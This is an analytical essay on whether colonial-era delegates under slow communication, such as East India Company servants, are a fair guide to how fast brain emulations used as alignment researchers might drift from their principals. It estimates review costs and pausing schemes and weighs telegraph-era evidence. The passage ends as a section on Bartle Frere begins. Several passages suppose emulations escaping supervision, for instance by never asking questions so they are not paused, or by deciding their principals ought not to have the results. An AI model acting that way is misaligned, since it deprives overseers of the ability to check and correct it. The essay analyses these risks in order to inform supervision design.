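# Historical Delegates under Slow Communication and Sped-Up Minds: Where the Comparison Fails

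## What is being compared, and what would make the comparison fail?

Before the electric telegraph, letters overseas took months, so governments and trading companies had to leave most decisions to the people they sent abroad. Many of those people came to pursue goals other than those they were sent to serve. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect the same problem with minds that run on computers much faster than human brains, because a human supervisor would seem as slow to answer as a head office on another continent. Jacob Cannell, for example, explicitly compares this situation to the pre-telegraph world.

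The East India Company, which traded with India from London and later governed much of it, is a typical case. It called its salaried officials servants. In the eighteenth century, a servant in Bengal took orders from directors in London. His letters to them went by sailing ship round the Cape of Good Hope and took roughly half a year to arrive, and the answer took about as long again. Meanwhile he bought goods, lent money and bargained with local rulers on his own judgement, and he knew far more than the directors did about prices and people in Bengal. Economists would call the directors his principal, meaning the person or body on whose behalf someone else acts, and would call him their delegate, or agent, meaning someone who acts for the principal with some freedom of decision. If the directors lost confidence in him, they could recall him, which meant ending his commission and bringing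 him back to answer for his conduct.

The other side of the comparison is a whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, which is software that would reproduce a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. None exists. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes that cause them. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

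Software need not keep the pace of the tissue it copies. The speed-up factor, *s*, is the number of years the fast mind lives through for each calendar year. Subjective time is time as the fast mind's own thinking counts it:

subjective time = *s* × calendar time

At *s* = 1,000, a supervisor who takes one day to answer a question leaves the emulation waiting for 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months. The emulation waits a year, as a Company servant did for London, if the supervisor is silent for 365/*s* days, which is under nine hours at *s* = 1,000 and a little over three and a half days at *s* = 100. Holden Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, considers speed-ups of thousands or even millions of times. He also points out that an operator could copy such a mind, or reset it by ending it and starting again from a saved state (a stored record of the mind at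 one moment).

### The proposal to run researchers faster

The comparison matters in practice because some people want to use emulations in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. The fullest public discussion of the plan is *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue available by November 2023. In it, David Dalrymple (davidad) defends a proposal he had presented in a short talk. The other participants are Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for emulation; Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and a host who writes as jacobjacob.

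The host says that people who worry about advanced AI usually see two options, slowing AI down or speeding up alignment research relative to it. Uploading, which means creating an emulation from a person's brain, is attractive because it seems to offer a third option, running alignment researchers faster without making them more productive per hour of thought. He compares this with OpenAI's earlier plan to build an automated alignment scientist, except that a mind of human origin might come with a better guarantee of good aims than a language model does.

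The whole proposal depends on that guarantee. At *s* = 1,000, an emulated researcher would live through a decade in under four days, and people's reasons for trusting the original person may not apply to what that person has become by the end of the week. One participant in the dialogue is reassured by the thought that when human minds go wrong, they do so in familiar human ways. If so, the record of how human delegates went wrong under slow communication is an obvious place to look for warnings.

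In the dialogue, Dalrymple estimates that scanning one central nervous system of about 1,400 cubic centimetres within ten years would take $120 billion worth of light microscopes. Technicians would first expand the tissue elevenfold in each direction so that the microscopes could resolve its synapses, the junctions between neurons. The expanded tissue would fill about 1.9 cubic metres. A suitable microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second, so the scan would require some 600,000 of them at $200,000 each. X-ray imaging at particle accelerators might bring the cost of the imaging hardware down to $3 billion, but only if researchers can tell from the shape of a neuron and its synapses which receptor proteins they hold. Dalrymple puts the chance that proteins in the neural membranes will be a serious obstacle at about 70 per cent.

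The host also recalls Dalrymple's warning that the first successful upload might be unable to form new memories, like the patient H.M., because the software would lack the rules by which synapses change with experience.

### Where emulation research stands

That warning applies to the field today. In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons lists what he thinks any emulation must include: a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity (changes in the wiring caused by activity). No existing model, even of a worm, has all of these.

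The main shortage is data. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution, and in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover half. Wiring is easier to map, because researchers can slice and photograph dead tissue slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete wiring diagrams for worms and fruit flies, but for humans only one sample of about a cubic millimetre, in which people have fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

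The most publicised work of 2026 was on the fruit fly. In March the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a software replica of 139,255 fly neurons walking and grooming in a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a company blog post, the replica cannot form a memory. In September a new map of the male fly's nervous system prompted many amateur demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code behind several of them and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. In some of the demonstrations, the behaviour came mainly from a flexible program added on top of the wiring diagram. He explains that the diagram gives the number of connections between neurons but not the exact strength and delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of each cell.

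Simulations at human scale are cruder still. Schons describes a 2024 run at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, with wiring extrapolated from an MRI scan of one author's brain. It covered about five minutes of biological time at 1/120 of real speed (*s* = 1/120). A machine would have to run that simplified model 120,000 times faster to reach *s* = 1,000. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data to be gathered over five years, though questions remain about its usefulness and feasibility.

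Schons guesses that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate, "likely a few decades away". Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because their makers will have to pool data from many brains. The alignment proposal was to upload a trusted researcher because people already knew how that researcher behaved, but a generic emulation would have no such record.

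### Too late, or too little

By 2026 sceptics were using facts like these to argue against the whole idea, partly on grounds of timing. Many of them expect AI to match people across most intellectual work within twenty years, and probably within ten, so on Schons's dates emulated researchers would arrive too late to help. Such AI would not produce emulations immediately either, because fixing, slicing and staining a brain are physical processes that take time, as is growing neurons for experiments. A careful team would also want to test the method on mice before destroying a human brain to scan it. The sceptics think emulation would take at least about six months after such AI arrives, if nearly everything worked the first time, and more likely over a year.

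The other part concerns speed and price, and bears directly on the historical comparison. A detailed brain model advances in steps of about 100 microseconds of simulated time, and all the processors must exchange results before the next step can begin. At speed-up *s*, each step must therefore finish within 100/*s* microseconds. With *s* = 5, that is 20 microseconds, which may be enough. With *s* = 100, it is one microsecond, about as long as a signal takes to cross the network between processors and return, which leaves no time for the calculation. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise name memory and the links between processors, rather than computing power, as the main hardware limits at mammalian scale.

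Schons estimates that a human-scale model would need 20,000 graphics processors. At two dollars per processor per hour, the model would cost $40,000 an hour to run, or $8,000 per subjective hour at *s* = 5. A senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour, and a purpose-built AI system would cost less.

If emulations could run at most five times faster than humans, the analogy with the East India Company would lose most of its force, because a supervisor would have to ignore an emulation for 73 days to impose the year-long wait that a Company servant in Bengal routinely bore. But the sceptics' figures assume present hardware and a model that keeps a great deal of biological detail. A model with less detail might run much faster, though nobody knows how much could be removed before the result stopped being the same person. Karnofsky's speedups of thousands and millions assume a mature technology.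 The worry about fast delegates therefore applies only if emulations come to exist, can learn, and run at hundreds or thousands of times human speed while people still depend on them and hope to direct them.

### Two kinds of drift

Drift is a delegate's conduct moving away from what the principal wants. The word covers two processes that can look identical from London.

An opportunistic delegate exploits weak supervision to pursue aims it already had. For example, a Company servant goes to Bengal to make his fortune. Once there, he realises that nobody can check his books for a year, and he begins to finance his own trade with the Company's money. He already wanted a fortune when he sailed, and the distance only gave him the chance to take it.

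In value change, the delegate comes to want different things. For example, an envoy arrives at a foreign court to press his government's claims. After ten years there, he believes the court is in the right and argues its side in his dispatches, though he may have taken no bribe and hidden nothing.

Local capture, which is drift caused by ties to people where the delegate works, can take either form. A merchant's bribe appeals to aims the official already had, while a long friendship may change those aims.

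The distinction matters because the two processes depend on different things. Opportunism depends on what the delegate stands to gain and on the chance of getting caught, so better records and surprise inspections reduce it even if letters travel no faster. An honest envoy who has changed his mind will pass every inspection of his accounts. The chance of such a change depends on how much he has lived through since his principal was last able to influence him, and a speed-up multiplies that experience. At *s* = 1,000, a weekend contains about five and a half subjective years.

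Emulated researchers could drift through either opportunism or value change. An opportunist who had always preferred a pet theory to the assigned problem might spend unobserved subjective months on it. Another researcher's values might change over thirty subjective years, until it concluded that the principals ought not to have the results. A useful researcher has to learn, and whatever allows an emulation to learn also allows its values to change. An emulation with H.M.'s amnesia could hardly change its values through experience, but it also could not carry a line of research from one day to the next.

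An emulation's values could also change in a way that has no counterpart in Bengal. If the software's rules for synaptic change were slightly wrong, the emulation's character might shift, much as some people's characters do during long-term drug use. Neither slow communication nor anything else in the historical record would explain that change.

### How an argument from analogy works

Nobody can observe an emulation, so any claim that it would behave like a Company servant has to rest on analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogical argument as one that starts from accepted similarities between two systems and infers a further one. Such arguments are generally inductive, so true premises support the conclusion to some degree but don't guarantee it. The entry also discusses analogy as an aid to discovery. History can help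 in this way even where it proves nothing, because someone who has read about the Company's frauds will think to ask who checks an emulation's work.

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, counts two situations as analogous when their parts stand in the same pattern of relations, whether or not the parts themselves are alike. So the comparison does not fail merely because one delegate was a man in a counting house and the other would be a program. However, *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* criticizes the simplest theory of analogy on the grounds that two things can share many properties without giving anyone reason to expect that they share a particular further one, so the inference needs additional premises.

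The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished three kinds of analogy between two systems. A positive analogy is a property that both systems have, a negative analogy is a property that only one has, and a neutral analogy is a property not yet known to be shared. A model is useful to the extent that it helps investigators find out which neutral analogies are positive and which are negative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's early model of the atom. The model's success with hydrogen showed that it had positive analogies to real atoms, but when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron, the neutral analogies proved negative.

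Sorted this way, the comparison has some clear positive analogies. Both delegates act on their own judgement while waiting for an answer, and both may come to know more about the work than the principal does. One clear negative analogy is that no director could restore a servant to the state he was in before he sailed. Whether a fast mind would drift is neutral, and listing more similarities and differences will not settle it.

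Looking at causes can help. Hesse treated the properties of a system as a network in which one property tends to promote or inhibit another. A similarity supports an inference when it includes the property that produced the effect. The same reasoning gives a test for a disanalogy, which is a difference between two cases that bears on the lesson drawn from comparing them. A difference defeats the lesson only if it removes the cause on which the lesson rested.

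Suppose the lesson is that delegates who can trade on their own account will neglect their principal's trade. An emulation has no body, but that doesn't affect the cause of the neglect. If an emulation could own nothing and had no use for money, the cause would be absent and the lesson would not apply. A difference that only weakened the cause would weaken the lesson. Even without the profit motive, an emulation might still be disloyal, because some other motive could lead it to neglect its principal, as profit led delegates to do in Bengal.

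An earlier dispute shows why the test is about causes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, drew on the conquests of Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque around the Indian Ocean. He argued that a small group with slightly better technology and more cunning can take over a region whose people vastly outnumber it, and he wanted to know how large a lead in AI would allow someone to do the same. A critic replied that smallpox had destroyed the American empires, so their conquest teaches little about small advantages in technology. Kokotajlo answered that Albuquerque had no help from disease. Both accepted that the lesson depends on what caused the conquests. But they were debating how small groups conquer, and even a correct account of how Cortés beat the Aztecs would not explain why agents disobey the people who send them.

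### The argument in four steps

The argument from historical delegates to fast minds usually appears as a brief remark. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Slow communication weakened principals' supervision of their distant delegates.
2. Delegates under weak supervision drifted.
3. A fast mind would face an even longer delay in subjective time.
4. So fast minds will drift.

The first two premises are historical claims that evidence can support or refute. Even if both are true, they may show only that servants had an opportunity to cheat. An unwatched servant still needs a motive, and if that motive was private trade or local friendship, weak supervision alone did not cause the drift. The argument therefore also needs the premise that whatever combined with weak supervision to cause drift in Bengal would also affect an emulation.

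The third premise follows from the definition of subjective time once *s* and the supervisor's response time are large enough. But it concerns the delay by the delegate's clock, while the first premise concerns what the principal could find out and do, which depended on the speed of ships. The two delays may not affect supervision in the same way.

"Drift" may also change meaning from one item on the list to the next. Much of the best-known evidence against Company servants concerns money, which suggests opportunism. People who fear a mind that has spent subjective centuries away from human company usually worry that its values will have changed. Evidence that unwatched officials enriched themselves does little to show that isolated officials come to hold new values. That stronger conclusion requires historical cases in which values changed.

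Finally, the conclusion is too strong. Some delegates served faithfully overseas for decades, and an inductive argument from those who drifted could show at most that fast minds are likely to drift under conditions like theirs.

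## Is a fast mind waiting for a reply in the same position as an official waiting for a ship?

The third premise of the argument was that a fast mind would face an even longer delay than the Company's servants did. If a reply takes calendar time *L* to arrive, the subjective wait is *s* × *L*, so ordinary office delays become very long:

| Time until the reply | *s* = 100 | *s* = 1,000 | *s* = 1,000,000 |
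|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 8 days | 83 days | 230 years |
| Overnight, 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. | 67 days | 1.8 years | 1,800 years |
| One day | 100 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| Friday 5 p.m. to Monday 9 a.m. | 267 days | 7.3 years | 7,300 years |

At *s* = 1,000, if a supervisor goes home at five and answers a question at nine the next morning, the emulation waits almost two years of its own time. A two-hour reply, which most offices would regard as prompt, means a wait of 83 days.

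### What the official was waiting for

In the first years of steam, a letter from London to Bombay and its reply took about twelve weeks at best. Charles Rathbone Low's *History of the Indian Navy* (1877) reports that English news of 7 March 1838 reached Bombay in 41 days, which people at the time thought extraordinary, and Calcutta in 54. A reply from Bombay travelling equally fast would have made the round trip 82 days. Homeward mail soon reached that speed. In May 1840, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, the minister responsible for India told the House of Commons that the last three mails had taken 39, 36 and 38 days. Under the old system, he said, people had waited four or five months.

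Eighteenth-century servants worked under that old system, and their letters often took even longer. The Gwillim Project's *Reading the Letters* puts the wait for a reply between India and England at a year or more at the start of the nineteenth century. Solar and Hens (2016), in *Ship speeds during the Industrial Revolution*, found that the Company's voyages to Asia became a quarter to a third shorter between the 1770s and the 1820s, mainly because copper sheathing on the hulls let ships sail faster and skip a stop near the Cape. A year is therefore a fair figure for the end of the eighteenth century but probably too low for the 1770s.

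Sailing accounts for only part of that year. Qatar Digital Library's *London to Basra in Twenty-Two Days* gives an average of 117 days for the passage from London to Bombay, so ships could in principle have carried a question out and an answer back in under eight months. But Laakso's *Across the Oceans* (2007) calculated that the fastest answers from India in 1812 and 1813 took over fourteen months. The Company sent 57 ships to Asia in 1812, but they sailed in convoys for safety, so people in England had only ten chances that year to send a letter. Only one ship left between mid-July and late December.

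Office work in London added to the delay. Lord Ellenborough, who in 1828 took charge of the government board that supervised the Company, was shocked to find the office dealing with events more than two years old. In the drafts from July and August 1832 that Laakso examined, the Company was answering letters from Bengal that were 253 to 820 days old. The voyage home took perhaps 150 of those days.

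An emulation's question would reach its supervisor in a fraction of a second. Practically all of *L* would be time the supervisor spends sleeping, reading, thinking or attending to someone else. Steamships and then the telegraph shortened the official's wait without requiring the directors to think any faster. Faster communication could not do the same for the emulation, because its message already travels almost instantly and the delay comes from the human brain.

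### Cannell's million-fold minds

In 2011 Jacob Cannell proposed measuring message delays in steps of thought, taking the shortest step for a neuron as about a millisecond. Before the telegraph, when messengers needed months to cross a continent, the delay was more than 10⁹ steps. A signal now crosses the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds, or a few hundred steps. If minds ran a million times faster on electronic hardware but signals travelled no faster, the delay would rise to about 10⁸ steps. Cannell compares this to the delays of the Roman Empire, or of America before the Civil War. He argues that when delays are this long relative to thought, groups develop new ideas faster than they can exchange them, and their languages and cultures grow apart.

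The multiplication is right, but the historical label exaggerates the delay. At *s* = 1,000,000, the quarter of a second a signal takes to cross the world would feel like just under three days. That is close to the two and a half days that mail took to travel the 270 miles between Falmouth and London in 1798, according to Laakso. The signal would seem as slow as a letter from Bengal only if *s* were about 60 million. At *s* = 1,000, it would seem to take about four minutes.

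Cannell was also describing fast minds that write to one another, delayed only by the time signals take to travel. Waiting for a human to reply would take much longer. At a million-fold speed-up, a person who took an hour to reply would keep the fast mind waiting for 114 years of its own time.

Cannell also discusses bandwidth, the amount of data that a connection carries per second. A speed-up multiplies every delay by *s* and divides bandwidth by *s*, so at a million-fold speed-up a gigabyte-per-second line would seem to carry a kilobyte per second, like an old telephone modem. He suggests that fast minds would have to keep a copy of most of the internet close by. That copy would help an emulated researcher look up a published result, but it could not contain a principal's decision on a question that had not yet come up.

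The essay's main conclusion was that very fast civilisations would turn inward instead of settling other stars, and readers raised several objections. Some thought Cannell was treating machines too much like impatient people. They said that a machine whose goals required a distant reply could wait for it, and that an uploaded human would not have to run at top speed all the time. One remarked that if he got bored watching a bullet cross a room, he would go to sleep for a few milliseconds. Another argued that patience depends on how long a mind expects to live and how far ahead it can plan, rather than on how quickly it thinks.

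Another critic doubted that a superhuman intelligence would experience a given delay as a human would. This doubt applies less to an emulation, which would by definition think as a particular person does and might well find a three-year wait hard to bear. The suggestion about sleeping weakens the comparison with Bengal more, because no Company servant could sleep through the wait for a reply.

### The principal's attention

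A human reader has limited bandwidth too. In this respect the principal of a fast mind is worse off than the directors were.

A director in London and a servant in Calcutta aged at the same rate. If the servant wrote one report a month and ships took six months, his reports arrived half a year late, but the directors still received one a month and had a month to deal with it. Slower ships would have increased the delay without changing how often reports arrived. Speeding up the mind that writes the reports makes them arrive more often. At *s* = 1,000, an emulation that writes one report every subjective month sends its supervisor 33 a day.

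The directors struggled with far less. The despatches the Company received and sent in 1812 filled 11,218 folio pages, or about 31 a day. Its London office had about 200 clerks, and by 1807 it was already two years behind with its answers. If the governments in India had lived at *s* = 1,000 and written as much in each of their own years, the office would have had to handle about 31,000 pages a day.

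The time that a principal can give to each subjective year of a delegate's life is

attention per subjective year = 365 × *R* / (*N* × *s*)

where *R* is the total reading time available each day and *N* is the number of emulations. One hundred emulations at *s* = 1,000 live through about 274 subjective years a day. One person who reads for eight hours has 480 minutes to divide among them, which is about a minute and three-quarters for each subjective year. For comparison, a manager who spends an hour a week with each member of staff gives each of them 52 hours a year. Giving the hundred emulations that much attention would take about 1,800 people, each reading for eight hours every day of the week.

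A shortage of attention also lengthens the delay. Suppose an emulation at *s* = 1,000 writes one page per subjective day, and its supervisor can check 200 pages per calendar day. After ten calendar days, the emulation has written 10,000 pages and the supervisor has checked 2,000. The supervisor will reach the latest page forty days later, when the emulation is 110 years older. *L* therefore keeps growing for as long as the emulation writes faster than the supervisor reads.

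A principal could employ other emulations to read at the same speed, but those readers would be delegates too, and somebody would have to supervise them.

The difference in speed does give the principal one advantage. While a servant in Bengal waited a year for instructions, ministries fell in London and wars began or ended, so the instructions could be out of date when he opened them. An emulation at *s* = 1,000 experiences a subjective year in less than nine hours of outside time. The principal's wishes and circumstances will usually change little in that time, and any large change is likely to be on the emulation's side.

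### Whether the work can wait

In 1800 Lord Wellesley, the governor-general in India, complained that he had gone nearly seven months without a line of news from England. He had to keep making decisions in the meantime, because wars and harvests took their course whether or not instructions had come. In 1829 the Company's chairmen admitted that London's instructions seldom arrived in time to be of use, except on general policy and on cases about individuals.

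An emulated researcher working on a mathematical problem is under no such pressure, because the problem will be the same after the supervisor has slept. The operator can pause the emulation when it asks a question and restart it when the answer is ready. The subjective wait is *L* multiplied by the speed at which the emulation runs during the wait. It is *s* × *L* at full speed and zero if the emulation is paused, in which case the answer would seem to follow the question immediately. The third premise is therefore true only of a fast mind that the operator leaves running.

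In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern Branwen considers a room from the Japanese cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z* whose occupants are forced to wait. Its door opens once a day, and the people inside live through a year between openings, so *s* = 365. They cannot leave early, send messages or receive supplies. A researcher whose hard drive fails in the first week may have wasted the year, and a team that takes a wrong approach has no outsider to point it out. The occupants also age, so someone who earned a dozen doctorates there would come out middle-aged. Branwen concludes that the room would have surprisingly few uses.

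He then lists ways an emulation would be better off. It would not age, and it could draw on power plants, factories and libraries outside. It could also send a message at any time. Replies arriving 365 times more slowly would be painful, but less so than a door that stays shut for up to a year. While it waited, it could switch tasks, or slow itself to real time if it had nothing useful to do. The Company's servants were somewhere between the two cases, since they could write whenever they liked but their letters left only when a ship did.

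Branwen is interested in whether speed would be useful, and for that purpose switching tasks is as good as pausing, but pausing is better at preventing drift. A paused emulation has no experiences, so its values cannot change and it cannot take advantage of the supervisor's absence. An emulation that slows to *s* = 1 experiences a one-day wait as one day, as a human colleague would. But an emulation that turns to another task at *s* = 1,000 lives through 2.7 years before the answer comes, and nobody supervises what it does or learns in that time.

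The operator would also need to choose when to pause an emulation. An emulation that paused only when it had a question could escape supervision by never asking one, much as a Company servant could leave awkward matters out of his letters. If the operator paused every emulation after each subjective month, supervision would not depend on the emulation choosing to ask questions.

Some work cannot wait for a supervisor's reply. An emulation defending a computer network against other fast programs might have to respond within thousandths of a second, and its supervisor could help it no more than London could help Wellesley. One of Cannell's readers pointed out that trading machines already act so quickly that they cannot usefully exchange messages with others more than a few kilometres away. Delegates doing such work would need wide discretion for the same reason colonial governors did.

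Laboratory research is at the other extreme. Branwen observes that the more concrete a field is, the less it gains from fast thinking, because patients and laboratory animals respond at their usual pace. An emulation that had ordered a month-long experiment could stay paused until the results came in without delaying the project, and the supervisor would have a month to read its work.

### What waiting costs

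People would build fast researchers for their speed, so pausing them may seem to defeat the purpose. How much speed it sacrifices depends on how often the reviews come and how long they last. If an emulation works for subjective time *w* between reviews, and stays paused for calendar time *L* during each one, then

effective speed-up = *w* / (*w*/*s* + *L*)

If *s* = 1,000 and each 30 subjective days of work are followed by a one-day review, the emulation works for 43 minutes, pauses for a day, and progresses on average 29 times as fast as a person. Reviewing its work once per subjective year instead raises the average to 267 times. Keeping the 30-day interval but shortening each review to two hours raises it almost as much, to 265 times.

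Faster hardware would barely help, because the effective speed-up approaches *w*/*L* as *s* grows, and *w*/*L* is 30 for monthly reviews that take a day. Branwen makes the general point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a task becomes faster, the unchanged parts come to take up nearly all the time.

Monthly reviews would therefore reduce the emulation's speed by about 97 per cent, but it would still do a decade's work in about four months. If the sceptics are right that present hardware would allow no more than *s* = 5, the same reviews would reduce the speed-up only from 5 to 4.3. The machines would not have to stand idle, since the operator could run one emulation while another waited for its review. Each project would take longer, but the total work done would fall only if there were too few reviewers.

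Competition is a harder problem, because it might lead a principal to decide against pausing even when they know that pausing is safer. Branwen thinks customers would pay for even his sealed room where a head start decides who wins, and he suggests that hedge funds would send in their analysts for a year. He also argues that as machines become faster, a team of people and machines spends nearly all its time on the human part of the work. Whoever can replace the people then gains most by doing so.

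This is economic reasoning from a thought experiment, but the Company's later history gives it some support. Its officials in Calcutta were in no hurry to send their letters, and when the ship *Isabella* reached London in April 1833, it delivered 31 that they had written between the previous April and November. Private merchants used whatever means of communication they could find. Laakso believes the Company's inefficiency must have been one of the main reasons for its final collapse. It cannot have been the only one, because Parliament took away the Company's trading monopolies, in India in 1813 and in China from 1834.

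The pressure on a principal would depend largely on how close the nearest rival was. Suppose a project needs a hundred subjective years of sequential work from one emulation. At *s* = 1,000 and without pauses, the work takes 36.5 days. A one-day review after each subjective year adds 100 days, and a one-day review after each subjective month adds 1,200 days, or more than three years. A principal four months ahead of an equally fast rival that never paused could hold the yearly reviews and still finish first. With a lead of just over a week, the principal would have time for seven reviews, or about one every fourteen subjective years.

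## Did slow communication cause the historical drift?

The argument's first two premises are that slow communication weakened supervision and that weakly supervised delegates drifted. Both could be true even if delay was only a permissive condition, one that allowed the drift without giving anyone a reason for it. The servant who sailed to Bengal already wanted a fortune, and delay only allowed him to pursue it.

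Delay might also create a motive. An official who has had to decide everything alone for twenty years may come to believe that nobody in London is fit to overrule him.

If delay were enough to cause drift, delegates who waited equally long for their letters would drift about equally, and faster messages would reduce drift everywhere. If delay only made drift possible, delegates with equally slow mail would behave differently depending on what they stood to gain. Faster messages would then help only where a delegate had a reason to disobey and head office used the messages to check on him. If delay created the motive to drift, drift would grow with the years a delegate spent deciding alone, and the habit would persist after the mail got faster.

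### Before and after the telegraph

The arrival of the telegraph was close to an experiment, because it shortened communication delays while the colonies and their rulers stayed much the same. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Headrick, 2010) reports that the first telegraph route between Britain and India, which opened in 1865 and ran overland through the Ottoman Empire, took more than six days on average to deliver a message. The submarine cable of 1870 cut that to about six hours.

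*Communicating Empire* (Fletcher, 2012) examines how such a change affected the government of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. The governor answered to the Secretary of State for the Colonies in London, and letters took about a month each way. He had to report everything he did, but on ordinary matters he acted first and London approved or disapproved afterwards. For more serious matters, such as declaring war, he needed London's consent in advance. The telegraph reached Ceylon in 1858, and in 1865 the governor began using it to correspond with London, with each telegram taking about four hours.

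Historians had generally assumed that this speed led ministers to control governors' decisions in advance instead of after the event, with ministers giving directions and governors asking permission. Fletcher tested this assumption by comparing telegrams with letters and memos from archives in London and Colombo. He examined the governor's messages to London and to regional officials, using three crises as case studies: an outbreak of cholera in 1877, a riot at Kotahena in 1883 and the collapse of the Oriental Bank Corporation.

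He concluded that the telegraph did not transform colonial government. Officials still sent more letters than telegrams and repeated in letters what they had already telegraphed. Telegrams were useful for short facts and late changes. In May 1873, for example, the governor telegraphed a proposal to pay gratuities to discharged riflemen a week before the relevant bill passed. An 1890 telegram read only "M Clark recommends his son", which a reader would not have understood without seeing the earlier letters.

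So slow mail was probably not the main reason that London left so much to its governor in Ceylon. But Fletcher studied how officials corresponded and did not count how often they disobeyed. If governors of Ceylon seldom defied London, there was little drift for the telegraph to remove. Steamships had also already cut the wait for a reply to two months by the time the telegraph arrived, so we cannot infer from Ceylon what a telegraph would have done in Bengal in 1770.

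In another test, Hill's *The Agency Problem of Empire* used governors' salaries from 1864 to 1911 and the spread of the telegraph to study how the Colonial Office kept distant governors in line. The Office may have paid an efficiency wage, which is more than a governor could earn elsewhere, so that he had something to lose if he was caught cheating. Or it may have used residual claimancy, which let him keep part of what was left after costs, so that he gained from good work even when nobody was watching. The telegraph helps separate the two because an employer who can watch more closely should need a smaller wage premium. Hill found that the Colonial Office relied mainly on a form of residual claimancy. If he is right, London dealt with distance largely by giving governors a stake in the result. However, his data cover pay and don't show how much drift remained.

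Other evidence points to a larger effect. During the Crimean War of the 1850s, Headrick writes, telegraph lines allowed the British and French governments to interfere in their generals' operations. Within India, the governor-general Lord Dalhousie reported in 1854 that messages between Calcutta and Bombay, which had once taken a month, now took less than a day. British officials credited the telegraph with saving their rule during the rebellion of 1857. Much of this evidence comes from enthusiasts, and it mostly concerns moving troops quickly, but the Crimean example shows ministers using faster communication to direct their delegates. Headrick also argues that the telegraph eventually weakened British control, because it spread political news among Indians as well as orders among officials.

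The record of territorial conquest is stronger evidence. Nearly a quarter of the great powers' territorial acquisitions since 1816 were inadvertent: people on the frontier took the land without authority, and leaders in the capital accepted it afterwards. An acquisition was significantly more likely to be inadvertent if the territory had no connection to the global telegraph network. Unlike Fletcher's letters and telegrams, these cases are themselves acts of drift, and they come from many empires over two centuries. They support the first premise, although territories without a telegraph may have been hard to supervise for other reasons.

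Officers' motives also mattered. Governments were more willing to keep land an officer had seized if doing so seemed unlikely to provoke a rival power, so an ambitious officer could hope that the British or Russian government would forgive him if he won. In the mid-1860s, a Russian officer in Central Asia exceeded his orders by taking the city of Chimkent, then disregarded them by taking Tashkent. Russia kept both cities. Faster mail would have done little to prevent the capture of Tashkent, because he already had orders and chose not to follow them.

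The telegraph seems to have mattered more on contested frontiers than in Ceylon, perhaps because a successful conquest could make an officer's reputation, whereas a governor gained little by defying London over riflemen's gratuities.

### Two companies with slow mail

If delay were the main cause of drift, companies with similar delays should have had similar trouble with their staff. The economic historians Ann Carlos and Stephen Nicholas studied the Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs from Indigenous hunters in what is now northern Canada. Carlos also compared it with the Royal African Company, which traded in gold and enslaved people on the West African coast. Both English companies were founded in the early 1670s and forbade or restricted private trade by their employees.

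Traders in Canada waited at least as long for instructions as those in West Africa, which ships could reach in any season. Ice closed Hudson Bay for most of the year and the Hudson's Bay Company's ships normally came once each summer, so a trader who wrote home in September read the answer the following August. Yet the company had more success in limiting private trade.

Both companies used oaths and bonds (sums that an employee or his backers would forfeit if he broke the rules), so oaths and bonds cannot explain the difference. Both companies also inspected their agents' accounts, and the Royal African Company sent detailed letters of instruction.

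Mortality probably explains part of the drift at the Royal African Company. Disease killed many of its men soon after they arrived, and a man who doubted he would live to collect a pension or a promotion had good reason to make money quickly. The company also had little time to learn whom it could trust. The Hudson's Bay Company, by contrast, could hire young men, increasingly from the Orkney Islands off Scotland, renew the contracts of the reliable ones and promote them over long careers. Carlos argued that this helped it build a culture in which employees expected one another to be loyal.

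Agents' opportunities to sell privately also differed. Around Hudson Bay, the only ship home usually belonged to the company, which could search it for private furs. On the African coast, an agent could deal directly with visiting rival traders, though his employers' letters might have arrived just as slowly as they did at Hudson Bay.

The two companies differed in too many ways to show how much each cause contributed, but comparing them still shows that a long delay did not by itself produce high drift. Mortality also seems to have influenced how the Colonial Office treated its governors. Hill's dissertation, also called *The Agency Problem of Empire*, found that the structure of governors' pay and London's ability to gather information about them varied with European death rates in the region. These arrangements persisted even when local conditions changed.

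Appointments mattered too. The International Growth Centre's *The recruitment and allocation of bureaucratic talent* describes research on British colonial governors who were related to their superior. The research found that this patronage had large economic costs and that even modest reforms could do much to limit the damage. Family ties did not affect how long a governor's letters took to arrive. Governors with such ties may have been less able rather than less loyal, but in either case the harm came from how London chose and treated them.

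### Bartle Frere and the Zulu War

In January 1879, British troops invaded the independent Zulu kingdom, in what is now South Africa, although the government in London had said it wanted to avoid war. Sir Bartle Frere, the High Commissioner in South Africa, was responsible for the invasion. Lord Carnarvon, the Colonial Secretary, had chosen him to unite the region's colonies and republics in a single British dominion, a plan known as confederation.

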